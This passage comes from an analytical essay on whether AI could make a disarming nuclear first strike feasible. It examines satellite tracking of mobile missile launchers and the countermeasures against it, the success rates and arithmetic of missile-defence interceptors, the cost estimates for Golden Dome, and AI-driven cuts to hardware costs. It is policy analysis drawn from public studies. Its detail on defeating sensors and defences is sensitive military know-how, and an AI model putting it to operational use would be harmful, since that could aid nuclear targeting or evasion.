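He started with what different radar modes can do. The mode that detects moving vehicles cannot detect a launcher that has stopped. Other modes can image a parked launcher but have other limits, such as a narrow field of view. He identified the tasks involved in tracking a moving vehicle, designed a set of satellite constellations to perform them, and tested each constellation by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a scenario many times with random variations. He also modeled the attacker's uncertainty about where the launchers were. He then simulated attacks on two adversaries based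 on real nuclear forces, one a peer of the attacker and the other weaker, to see how much coverage the attacker needed.

The answer was 50 satellites or more, depending on conditions, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. That is well above some earlier estimates. The Stanton Foundation proposal reports significant gaps in a 21-satellite constellation that Lieber and Press analysed in 2017, and also estimates that an attacker would need dozens.

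MacDonald also found that a range of cheap or already available countermeasures would work against the satellites. He therefore thought current or future radar constellations were unlikely to do much to undermine mobile missiles. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford University, MacDonald (2023) went further and argued that simple operating habits could make the missiles survivable today. He thought other scholars had underestimated the difficulty of tracking the launchers because they implicitly assumed that the owners would operate them badly.

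The cost estimate is easier to overturn than the finding on countermeasures. At $300 billion for 50 satellites, each would cost $6 billion, and a country that learned to build them far more cheaply could afford hundreds. More satellites would close the gaps in coverage, but their radar still could not penetrate a metal roof, so the finding on countermeasures does not depend on the price.

MacDonald also made a more limited claim about the future in 2023 than in the thesis. He said that technical countermeasures, some already deployed, could keep mobile missiles survivable "into the near future". But an owner can operate its launchers badly. Winter-Levy noted that the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to adapt when the United States learned to track its submarines, even though it had strong reasons to adapt quickly.

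### American and Chinese satellites

Pimpale puts the current interval between radar passes over a given region at about 30 minutes. The hypothetical launcher could move 15 kilometres in that interval, which is more than enough time to reach the next shelter. Image quality is less of an obstacle. Older radar satellites had trouble with moving objects, but with better signal processing, even commercial ones can now image a moving truck.

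The United States plans to close the gap with satellites built for ground moving target indication (GMTI), a radar technique that detects vehicles by their motion. The satellites are meant to replace the E-8 JSTARS, an aircraft that carried a similar radar, and the first launches are due in 2028. The number of satellites and their radar resolution are secret, but the programme's goals include persistent coverage. Pimpale believes a constellation able to track trucks continuously across an entire country could be built today without any lead in AI.

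Following trucks is easier than knowing which of them carries a nuclear missile. Pimpale reasons that the E-8 could tell tanks from trucks and that its replacement almost certainly can too. But launchers are harder to pick out because they are heavy wheeled vehicles, whereas tanks run on tracks and look very different from trucks. A satellite also has to tell launchers from similar vehicles at a much greater distance than an aircraft would.

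China is working on the same capability, and Pimpale expects it to be ready at about the same time, though Chinese officials have said less about it. China has also already tried a different approach. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes Ludi Tance-4, the first imaging radar in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same region as the Earth turns. A companion satellite, Yaogan-41, takes optical images from a similar orbit. Together they provide the continuous view that low satellites lack, but the radar's resolution is about 20 metres, the length of a large launcher, which would fill roughly one pixel. The journal emphasises the satellites' view of oceans and coasts, and ships are a much more suitable target. China would need the ability to find mobile launchers in a nuclear war with Russia, but not with the United States, which has no land-based ones.

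Russia is also spending more on finding mobile launchers. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, found that all three countries were sharply increasing this spending. It warned of more dangerous crises and of arms races, since a state can offset better tracking by building more weapons.

### What AI adds to the search

American satellites, aircraft and signals intercepts probably already produce more data than human analysts can examine. Winter-Levy described finding launchers in that data as a classic pattern-recognition problem and a proven use of AI. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and public sources give their weight, speed and appearance. A system trained on images of them could search a country's roads as fast as new pictures arrived. Winter-Levy thought such a system might shrink the area an attacker had to search and bombard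 by orders of magnitude.

Software can also combine sources. A radar might detect a heavy vehicle at night, an optical satellite might photograph it after dawn, and an intercepted signal might show which unit it belonged to. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes AI that merges radar and optical images as part of a system capable of constant, almost real-time surveillance of the globe. That claim is hard to reconcile with half-hour gaps between radar passes. AI shortens the time between taking an image and understanding it, but it can't analyse images that no satellite took.

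Recognition also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other heavy trucks, and the software mistakes only one truck in 10,000 for a launcher. It will report 100 false launchers, as many as there are real ones. Parade photographs show clean launchers in daylight, so they may not help the software much in recognizing one parked under a net in snow.

An attacker could avoid this problem by following each launcher from the moment it leaves its garrison, so that the software does not have to recognise it again. The software would then have to avoid confusing the launcher with other traffic. If it made the right choice 99% of the time when two vehicles passed close together, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 60% chance of still following the right one after 50 such encounters. Better AI could raise that accuracy, and an occasional sharp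 image could correct a mistake. A defender could lower the accuracy by sending several similar trucks into a tunnel together.

Pimpale does not think AI is the limiting factor here. He expects it to speed up manufacturing somewhat, merge images from different satellite constellations, and help develop more exotic sensors to find launchers under cover.

### Ways to hide on land

Pimpale examines each sensor, drawing on MacDonald's later article *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025), and finds a way to counter nearly all of them.

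| Sensor | Its advantage | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellite | Works at night and through cloud | Shelters, mountains, metal mesh over roads, jamming, decoys |
| Optical satellite | Sees into deep valleys and through mesh | Darkness, cloud, opaque fabric, decoys |
| Laser tuned to exhaust gas | Could reveal a running engine under mesh | Sealed tunnels, electric power, other trucks |
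| Hidden ground sensor | Works even beside a sealed tunnel | A search of the route once one is found |
| Drone | Can inspect a site closely | Air defences |

Mountains help hide launchers because a radar satellite images the ground from the side, so a ridge casts a shadow in the image as it would in low sunlight. Russia and China deliberately route many patrols through such terrain. Imaging from several angles can fill in some of the shadows, but deep valleys may remain hidden.

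On flatter ground, a fine metal net over a road blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Ukraine has put up net tunnels against drones, which shows that an army can build them in large numbers. Pimpale adds that the mesh would interfere with phones and satellite navigation, so a government would probably use it on a few hundred miles of remote state-owned road rather than on public highways. A layer of opaque cloth would also hide the road from optical satellites. He estimates that a defender could do all this in weeks or months.

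Other measures have drawbacks for the defender. A jammer hides the radar echo in noise, but it also reveals its own position, so the defender would need decoy jammers too. Decoy launchers have to behave like real ones, which ties up crews and equipment. In a crisis, as Lalwani noted, a state could attack the satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gap in coverage, but that would be highly provocative when both sides feared a nuclear war.

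An attacker might respond to the tunnels with satellites that detect exhaust gas. They would shine laser light at two frequencies, one of which the gas absorbs, and compare the reflections. Satellites already measure methane from industrial sites, but detecting a single truck's fumes from orbit would require much more powerful lasers and more sensitive detectors. The United States has announced no plans for such a constellation. If one were built, the defender could seal and ventilate its tunnels or power its launchers from an electric rail, though either would be expensive.

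Pimpale argues that by that stage the defender has given up much of what made mobile launchers attractive, because launchers that were cheap and could use any road in the country now run inside a costly fixed installation. He compares the result to the shelter networks the United States designed for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

The comparison is fair on cost, but a launcher in a long tunnel is still hidden. The attacker knows where the tunnel is but not which part to hit, so it has to destroy the whole length or accept that some launchers will survive. Pimpale himself expects many to survive in that case. China also has a head start because it already has tunnels across large mountainous areas.

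His argument is strongest when the defender has put its launchers on the road but has not yet covered the routes with netting. He thinks satellites and image analysis could plausibly find nearly all of the launchers in that case, so he sees particular value in developing the sensors secretly. But the American programme is public, its first satellites are not due until 2028, and netting the routes takes only months. Russia or China would have to ignore several years of warning to be caught without netting.

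### How safe Chinese launchers have been

Chinese scholars have been less confident in their country's missiles than these countermeasures might suggest. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) examined whether Space Radar, a proposed American satellite constellation, could track the DF-31, a road-mobile missile. Li Bin, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, doubted that the satellites could follow the launchers persistently if China took fairly simple precautions. He still concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor information by hitting more places.

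In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China's nuclear forces would have survived a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, he found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". He inferred that China's leaders must have a very low standard for effective deterrence and be content if the enemy could not rule out retaliation.

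Wu and MacDonald appear to disagree because they asked different questions. MacDonald studied whether satellites could track launchers whose owner took care to hide them, while Wu estimated whether enough of China's forces would survive particular attacks. Wu's latest case is also 16 years old and predates China's new silo fields. An attacker that uses warheads on silos has fewer left to spread over the areas where mobile launchers might be.

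The two Chinese studies cast doubt on whether mobile missiles have ever been wholly safe. They also suggest that deterrence did not require complete safety. China's retaliation may have been uncertain in 1984, 2000 and 2010, but neither superpower attacked.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

The 1991 Gulf War tested how well an air force could hunt mobile launchers, though Iraq's carried no nuclear weapons. Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. According to the Atlantic Council (2017), American-led coalition aircraft flew some 2,400 sorties over suspected launch areas in western Iraq, watching for the flash and plume of a launch to hit the vehicle before it escaped. They observed 42 of the launches but had minimal success in destroying the launchers. According to RAND's *Planning a Ballistic Missile Defense System of Systems*, this failure helped create interest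 in missile defence.

These figures overstate how well a disarming strike would find launchers. The aircraft found the launchers because the launchers had just fired. Destroying a launcher at that point may prevent it from firing again, which was worth doing against Iraq, but a nuclear missile would already be on its way.

The coalition also controlled the air, so its aircraft could wait near likely launch areas and return day after day. Nobody could do that over Russia or China before a surprise attack. Pimpale notes that both countries' air defences can detect and shoot down most drones, that covering the patrol areas would take dozens of high-flying drones, and that most drones are slow enough to give the defender time to react. Detecting even one would alert the defender. The attacker would have to rely mainly on satellites, which cannot stay over a suspected hiding place.

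In one respect, the comparison understates what a nuclear attacker could do. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher whose position is known only roughly, while the coalition's pilots had to hit each launcher with a conventional weapon. But a nuclear attacker would have only minutes to search, not the weeks the coalition had.

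## Third condition: missile defence must absorb what survives

Pimpale expects the retaliation after a first strike to consist of a few dozen missiles from submarines the strike missed, a handful of mobile launchers and any silos that launched in time. A defence against that salvo can be far smaller than one meant to stop an intact arsenal.

Missile defence would still have to work almost perfectly. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, estimates that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. The study examined attacks by one to ten North Korean missiles and left out the more sophisticated forces of Russia and China. One surviving Russian or Chinese submarine could fire a slightly larger salvo of better missiles, so the study's results are probably too optimistic about how well defences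 would work after a disarming strike on either country.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal interception

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of flight, known as the boost phase. Satellites can easily see the exhaust, and the missile hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But an interceptor has little time to reach it. Lamb and colleagues calculate that even a fast interceptor launched from the sea off North Korea could not catch that country's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 soon enough to protect the north-eastern United States. If the missile came from a hidden submarine, the attacker would not know where to station its ships or aircraft.

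A rival can make boost-phase interception harder by building missiles that burn their fuel faster or by launching several at once. A hit may stop the rocket without destroying the warhead, which falls short of its target and might explode in another country.

In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may allow several attempts to intercept them. One interceptor base can also protect a very large area. But without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A rival can release balloons and debris alongside each warhead, or hide the warhead inside a balloon. The rival can also set off a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere to disrupt the radars that track the warheads.

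The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, and it lasts less than a minute. Air slows the lighter decoys, which makes the warheads easier to pick out, but an interceptor has time to protect only a small area. Although the American Sprint missile of the 1960s accelerated at about 100 times the force of gravity, a large city might have needed several batteries. A rival can defeat a terminal defence by sending more warheads than the local battery can engage, or by attacking a city that has no battery.

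A boost-phase defence has to hit each missile, while a defence in the later phases has to hit each warhead. If a submarine fires ten missiles with five warheads each, the defence faces ten targets during the first few minutes and 50 after that, plus decoys.

### What 44 interceptors could stop

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system now deployed to defend the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers into the path of a warhead and destroys it by collision. The system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, which gives the 55% success rate that Pimpale uses.

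If each shot has an independent chance k of success, the chance that n shots stop a warhead is:

P = 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

If k, the chance that one interceptor stops a warhead, is 55%, four interceptors stop a warhead about 96% of the time. Firing four at each warhead, the United States could engage 11 warheads before it ran out of interceptors, and it would have a 63% chance of stopping them all. One Chinese missile submarine carries about 12 warheads, and Russia's submarines carry an average of about 54 each.

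More interceptors would help, but defending against 50 warheads would take a great many. The table assumes that every shot is independent and there are no decoys.

| Success per shot | Shots per warhead | Interceptors needed for 50 warheads | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 50 | 22.5 | practically zero |
| 55% | 4 | 200 | 2.1 | 12% |
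| 55% | 8 | 400 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 80% | 4 | 200 | 0.1 | 92% |

Raising the success rate from 55% to 80% therefore does as much good as doubling the number of shots.

The 55% figure comes from only 20 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. If it is a third, taking four shots at each of the 50 warheads would let about ten through. If it is three-quarters, there would be an 82% chance of stopping them all. The tests were also easier than a war would be. The crews worked from a script, only two of the targets had the range of an intercontinental missile, and in every successful test the sun lit up the target against a dark background. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

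The Pentagon plans to add 21 Next Generation Interceptors, each with several kill vehicles, and expects the first to be ready in 2028. Navy ships could also carry scores to hundreds of SM-3 Block IIA interceptors. In November 2020, one launched from a ship destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, though in highly favourable conditions. Lamb and colleagues write that the combined stock of interceptors would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. This is some of the best evidence that the United States could meet the third condition against China, but it may have to fire several interceptors at each warhead and more at the decoys.

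A Chinese attacker would be much worse off, because China has no known nationwide defence against intercontinental missiles and a single American submarine carries about 90 warheads. Russia's missile defence system protects only Moscow.

### Why shots can fail together

The calculations above assume that each shot succeeds or fails independently. But if all the interceptors have the same design fault, or all steer towards the same decoy balloon, firing more of them does not help. Suppose that each warhead has a 10% chance of having a decoy that fools every interceptor. Four shots would then stop 86% of warheads instead of 96%, and no number of shots could stop more than 90%. About seven of the 50 warheads would arrive. If the decoys instead worked for either all 50 warheads or none, there would be a 10% chance that all 50 got through.

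Decoys that only sometimes work still use up interceptors. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, 44 interceptors fired four at each object can engage 11 objects, of which about one is a warhead.

An attacker could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss. At a 55% success rate, with a limit of four shots, this takes about 1.7 shots per warhead on average. The 44 interceptors could then engage about 25 warheads instead of 11. But the American system has never been tested this way, and Lamb and colleagues doubt that its sensors could reliably confirm that an interceptor had destroyed a warhead rather than a decoy.

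Missile defences have done better in the Middle East. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences probably stopped 60% to 80% of the rest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* also cites a claimed success rate of 80% to 90% for Israel's Iron Dome against short-range weapons, but argues that these results don't show that a national defence against nuclear missiles would work. The Israeli interceptors mostly operate inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless, and intercontinental warheads arrive more than twice as fast as the Iranian missiles did. About ten Iranian warheads hit their targets and caused little damage, but they could have destroyed ten cities if they had been nuclear.

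### Why interceptors in orbit have to be so numerous

A submarine could fire from almost anywhere in the ocean, so the attacker would need boost-phase interceptors within reach of every possible launch point. The only practical way to do this is to put them in low orbit. The United States first seriously pursued the idea in the late 1980s with Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for up to 10,000 small orbiting interceptors that the Clinton administration cancelled in 1993.

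Interceptors in low orbit cannot hover over one place, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch site to hit the missile. Lamb and colleagues assume that an interceptor could fire 45 seconds after the launch of a Hwasong-18 and would have to hit it within about two more minutes. At four kilometres a second, the interceptor could travel at most 480 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers only about one 700th of the Earth's surface, so if 700 interceptors were spread evenly around the globe, only one would be in range on average, and sometimes none would be. Lamb and colleagues estimate that the United States would need about 1,600 to always have at least one in range.

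North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for longer, which gives an interceptor nearly twice as much time to reach it. The interceptor can therefore travel nearly twice as far and cover nearly four times the area, so 400 interceptors would be enough.

A salvo makes the problem worse because each interceptor can be used only once. If ten missiles are launched together from one place, ten interceptors have to be nearby. The table gives the study's estimates.

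| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures assume that the defender fires once at each missile and that no shot fails. They are also for a defence that does not cover Alaska or parts of the northern United States.

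A submarine's missiles may be slightly easier to intercept than ten missiles launched at once. Pimpale writes that submarines can fire about one missile a minute, and Lamb and colleagues estimate that fresh interceptors move into range roughly every 200 seconds. On those figures, the attacker would have to intercept about four missiles at a time, which would take about 6,400 interceptors if the missiles were like the Hwasong-18. The attacker would need more interceptors if a crew fired faster or two submarines were close together. The satellites in Lamb and colleagues' study also stay within 45 degrees of the equator, so they would not cover Russia's Arctic bastions.

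*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models the same problem for several kinds of missile. The United States would need several thousand interceptors to cover the densest of China's new silo fields, which has 110 silos, on the most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands on less optimistic ones. If China launched the missiles in those silos on warning, the salvo would be far larger than the ten missiles that most of these designs are meant to stop.

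### What a space layer would cost

Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs 1,000 kilograms and that a reusable rocket can put a kilogram into orbit for $100, so launching them all would cost $10 billion. Building them would cost another $10 billion, at $100,000 each. To get that price, he starts with an official estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money, and reduces it to account for mass production and for AI doing most of the design work.

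Other estimates are far higher. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for the US Congress, priced a complete national missile defence in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the space layer would have 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million each. The layer could fire two shots at each of ten missiles.

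| Estimate | Interceptors in orbit | Attack they are meant to stop | Cost | Does it include replacements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale | 100,000 | Ten missiles fired from one place | About $20 billion | No |
| Lamb and colleagues | 5,500 | Ten liquid-fuel missiles, with 30 seconds to decide | $100 billion to $180 billion | No |
| Stein and colleagues | Several thousand to tens of thousands | Various Russian, Chinese and North Korean forces | Tens to hundreds of billions of dollars at first | Yes, as an extra fifth of the initial cost each year |
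| CBO | 7,800 | Ten missiles, with two shots at each | $743 billion over 20 years | Yes, about 30,000 satellites in all |

The satellites would need replacing about every five years, because the thin air at these altitudes slows them until they fall out of orbit. Keeping 100,000 of them in place for 20 years would take about four sets, or roughly $80 billion at Pimpale's prices. An attacker planning a single strike wouldn't need them for 20 years, but might still need some replacements, because Pimpale allows three to five years for construction and the first satellites could be burning up by the time the last ones were launched.

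Most of the disagreement is about the price of each interceptor. CBO's figure is more than 200 times Pimpale's. Stein and colleagues used $1.3 million, 13 times his figure, and called even that an unlikely best case. They note that the kill vehicle on some current ground-based interceptors cost about $60 million in today's money, although the Pentagon bought only a few.

Cheaper launches cannot close the gap, because launches make up less than 5% of CBO's total cost estimate. CBO already assumes a launch price of $500 a kilogram, whereas older studies assumed about $10,000 a pound (Defense News, 2025). Weight could still be a problem for Pimpale. *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem* (defensehub), a second-hand summary of a paper by the physicist David Wright, gives the weight of a capable boost-phase satellite as 2,490 kilograms. At that weight and CBO's launch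 price, putting 100,000 satellites into orbit would cost about $125 billion.

However, Pimpale overestimates how many interceptors are needed. He assumes 10,000 for each missile in a salvo, about six times as many as Lamb and colleagues calculate for a solid-fuel missile. Even at CBO's price, the 16,000 interceptors that Lamb and colleagues calculate for a salvo of ten missiles would cost about $350 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford them over several years if it considered them important enough. Pimpale's figure of $20 billion depends on a fall in prices that nobody has yet achieved for similar military hardware.

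### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a defence of this sort. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile shield that would include large numbers of boost-phase interceptors in space. The shield, first called Iron Dome for America, was later renamed Golden Dome. That May, he said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

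The Pentagon has not published a full design for Golden Dome, so CBO based its own on the president's order. CBO's version has four layers of interceptors and would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes the upper ground-based layer as three sites with 60 interceptors each. If each interceptor carried one kill vehicle and four interceptors went to each warhead, the 180 interceptors could engage 45 warheads.

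The space and ground layers would be much more effective together. Suppose ten missiles carry five warheads each, and every interceptor has a 55% chance of success. Two shots at each missile in the boost phase would leave about two missiles, with ten warheads. Four shots at each warhead would then take about 40 ground-based interceptors, fewer than the United States has today. The chance that no warhead got through would be 68%, compared with 12% for 200 ground-based interceptors alone.

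That still leaves about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city, and the true risk could be higher because the layers may interfere with each other. Lamb and colleagues warn that a boost-phase hit can leave an intact warhead tumbling among pieces of the rocket, making it harder for midcourse interceptors to find. There is also no test record to show that an interceptor in orbit would succeed 55% of the time.

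CBO concluded that its design would be far more capable than current American defences but that Russia or China could overwhelm it with a large attack. CBO did not assess what the system could do after a first strike had destroyed most of the rival's missiles, which is the case Pimpale has in mind.

Guetlein rejects the outside estimates. He told lawmakers that such groups take the cost of an old system and "multiply it out" (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out that CBO had to assume the number and type of space-based interceptors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, who had earlier put the cost at about $3.6 trillion over 20 years, said the gap between CBO's estimate and the official one could only mean that the administration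 was not building what the order described (Responsible Statecraft).

Harrison's explanation fits Guetlein's own acknowledgement that space-based interceptors may be too expensive to build, reported in Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). Without them, Golden Dome would lose its boost-phase layer and have to rely on the later phases, in which each warhead is a separate target.

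Space-based interceptors were still in development in May 2026. The Space Force had awarded 12 companies agreements worth a combined total of up to $3.2 billion, and several of the companies had announced prototype designs. The Space Force aims to demonstrate a working capability by 2028. Senator Jeff Merkley's office reported in *CBO Tells Merkley* that Congress had provided about $25 billion for missile defence under the programme and that the Pentagon was seeking another $17 billion. In September, Stein and colleagues still complained that Guetlein would not release details of the design. A demonstration in 2028 would show whether the technology works, but the system would need thousands of satellites to stop a submarine's salvo.

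### What AI could improve

Pimpale expects AI to improve the kill vehicles, whose technology dates from the 1990s. Much of their performance depends on software, and engineers can test a kill vehicle much more cheaply than a whole rocket. Better software could combine radar and infrared data to tell a warhead from a decoy and steer more accurately in the last seconds. Because he also expects cheaper manufacture, he thinks improved ground-based interceptors could very probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

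That is 320 warheads. At today's 55% success rate, it would take about ten shots at each, or 3,200 kill vehicles, to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. This is consistent with Pimpale's plan, which imagines hundreds of interceptors carrying tens of kill vehicles each. But the calculation again assumes that the shots fail independently, and decoys are the main reason to doubt that.

Training software to recognise decoys requires examples, and there are very few. The United States carried out 20 intercept tests in 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million each. As of 2021, none had included complex countermeasures. The decoys used in tests were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. Russia and China keep their decoys secret and can change them.

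Simulations can supply any number of training examples, but only of decoys the programmers have thought of. The Pentagon's testing office found that current simulations lag behind realistic threats. A system trained on these simulations might do very well in tests and then make the same mistake with every interceptor in a war. And if a balloon with a warhead inside gives off the same signals as an empty one, better software can't tell them apart.

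Lasers might help distinguish warheads from decoys by producing new information. A laser pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface and give it a slight push, which would change a light decoy's course much more than a heavy warhead's. Pimpale thinks this is a better use for lasers than trying to destroy warheads, because it needs much less energy. Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt solid-state laser in 2023, but the attacker would still have to put lasers within range of the warheads and observe very small changes in their paths. The budget request for 2022 included no money for a separate Pentagon project to track and identify objects with lasers on drones.

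AI could also shorten the time between detecting a launch and firing an interceptor. Lamb and colleagues estimate that removing a 30-second decision pause cuts the number of interceptors needed against ten solid-fuel missiles from 36,000 to 16,000. Faster analysis of the missile's path might reduce that number further. But nobody would have time to check the system's output before it fired. Stein and colleagues warn that a system that reacts within 15 seconds might fire at a peaceful space launch. That would be especially dangerous before a surprise attack, since it could reveal the defence and alert the rival.

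### Weapons that avoid the defence

Most of these defences are designed to intercept missiles that follow a predictable path through space. Russia and China have developed other weapons partly to get around them.

Hypersonic glide vehicles ride into space on an ordinary missile, then glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. Their paths are hard to predict, which makes them difficult for midcourse interceptors to hit, but a boost-phase interceptor can destroy the missile before it releases them. Gliders are also heavy. Russia's new Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads or only three Avangard gliders. No submarines are known to carry gliders now, but Pimpale estimates that a surviving submarine might carry three to five in future. The United States is developing satellites to track gliders and a ship-based interceptor to shoot them down. Pimpale thinks these could cope with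 a small number of gliders, but the interceptors would have to be near every city that the rival might attack.

Cruise missiles fly low within the atmosphere, so neither orbiting interceptors nor midcourse defences can stop them. Ordinary air defences can, if they detect the missile in time and are close enough. Most have a limited range, and Pimpale expects a first strike to destroy most of the aircraft and submarines that would carry them. Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile still in development, is a possible exception because its range is theoretically unlimited. Russia could launch it from deep inside its own territory and send it around known defences.

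Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 80 feet long. Russia says it can explode off an enemy coast and flood a city with radioactive water. No missile defence could stop it. Outsiders have not confirmed that it works, and Pimpale calls it the least credible of these threats. He argues that a first strike would probably destroy the submarines that carry it, and that sonar near coastal cities could detect it in time for ordinary torpedoes to intercept it.

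His confidence seems too high if Russia's claims are true. Poseidon can reportedly travel at up to 100 knots, faster than most torpedoes, so an interceptor would have to meet it from ahead. Russia might also place Poseidons on the seabed in advance, where they would survive the loss of their submarines. The attacker would then have to find them before the strike or guard every major port afterwards.

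## How AI could cut the cost and time of building the means

AI could help an attacker in two ways. It could be part of the attacker's equipment, such as software that spots a launcher in a satellite image or distinguishes a warhead from its decoys. It could also help people design and build satellites, drones and interceptors faster and at lower cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* deals with the first. It considers algorithms written for specific tasks, such as merging surveillance data quickly enough to follow mobile launchers in nearly real time, but not more general systems that could devise new methods.

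Pimpale's argument depends mainly on the second. He thinks that cost and production volume have held back missile defence more than physics has, and that the requirements for a disarming strike have always been physically possible to meet but far too expensive on the necessary scale. This fits interceptors in orbit well, since the attacker mainly needs a great many of them, but it fits submarines and decoys less well. Cheaper radar satellites do not help if a slow, deep submarine leaves no wake for them to detect, and a defence with ten times as many interceptors still fails if one type of decoy works against all of them.

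### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other side's spending. The idea comes from Cold War debates about missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio is ten to one against the defence, so a state that keeps building missiles can bankrupt one that keeps building interceptors. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be ten to one in the defence's favour.

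In the example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but he predicts in his article only that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. More generally:

ratio = n·I / M

Here I is the price of an interceptor, M is the price of a missile, and n is the number of interceptors the attacker has to buy for each missile its rival adds. If the missile carries five warheads and the attacker fires four interceptors at each, n is 20, and even at $100,000 each, those 20 interceptors cost twice as much as the missile. For interceptors in orbit, n is far larger because most of them are out of range at any moment. Physicists estimated for the American Physical Society that each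 extra solid-fuel missile in a salvo would require about 1,600 more interceptors. At $100,000 each, those would cost $160 million.

A successful first strike improves the cost ratio for the attacker. If it destroys 95% of the rival's missiles before launch, the rival has to build 20 more missiles, for $20 million, for one more to survive on average. The attacker needs interceptors only for that survivor, although it also has to pay for the sensors and weapons that destroy the other 19. A rich state can also sustain an unfavorable cost ratio for some time if its rival is much poorer.

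### Testing the tenfold saving

To support his forecast, Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending. Administration, which includes finance, legal work, compliance and business development, takes another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing and launching what they sell. Pimpale expects AI to take over most of the work in research and development and in administration, because it is mainly mental.

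If research and administration cost nothing, total costs would fall about twofold for a company that spends 51% on production and 3.2-fold for one that spends 31%. Real savings would be smaller, because AI costs money to run and part of the research budget pays for propellant, test facilities and hardware. A tenfold saving therefore requires large cuts in production costs too. The table shows the cuts needed, assuming that research and administration are free.

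| Cut in production costs | Total saving if production is 51% of spending | Total saving if production is 31% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| Half | 3.9 times | 6.5 times |
| 80% | 9.8 times | 16 times |

Pimpale answers that production also includes a lot of white-collar work, by manufacturing, quality and test engineers. Companies also pay high prices for components because their suppliers make so few of them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers the cost of research and testing, which the supplier has to recover from a small number of sales.

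The star tracker shows that large savings are possible, but not all of them would come from AI. A supplier with an order for 100,000 star trackers could spread the cost of design and testing over all of them, whether people or machines did that work. A rival without an AI lead could place the same order. Once research is a tiny part of the price of each unit, making it free saves very little, because most of the rest is materials, machinery and factory labour.

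Pimpale's estimates for rockets also suggest a smaller effect. Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket costs the company about $5.7 million per launch, including research on future rockets. He expects AI to cut the cost of a similar interceptor rocket to $1 million or $2 million, roughly a three- to sixfold reduction. For a complete ground-based interceptor, he forecasts a fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But he thinks a company like SpaceX could perhaps build today's interceptor for a quarter of the price without any AI, in which case AI would account for about a sixfold reduction.

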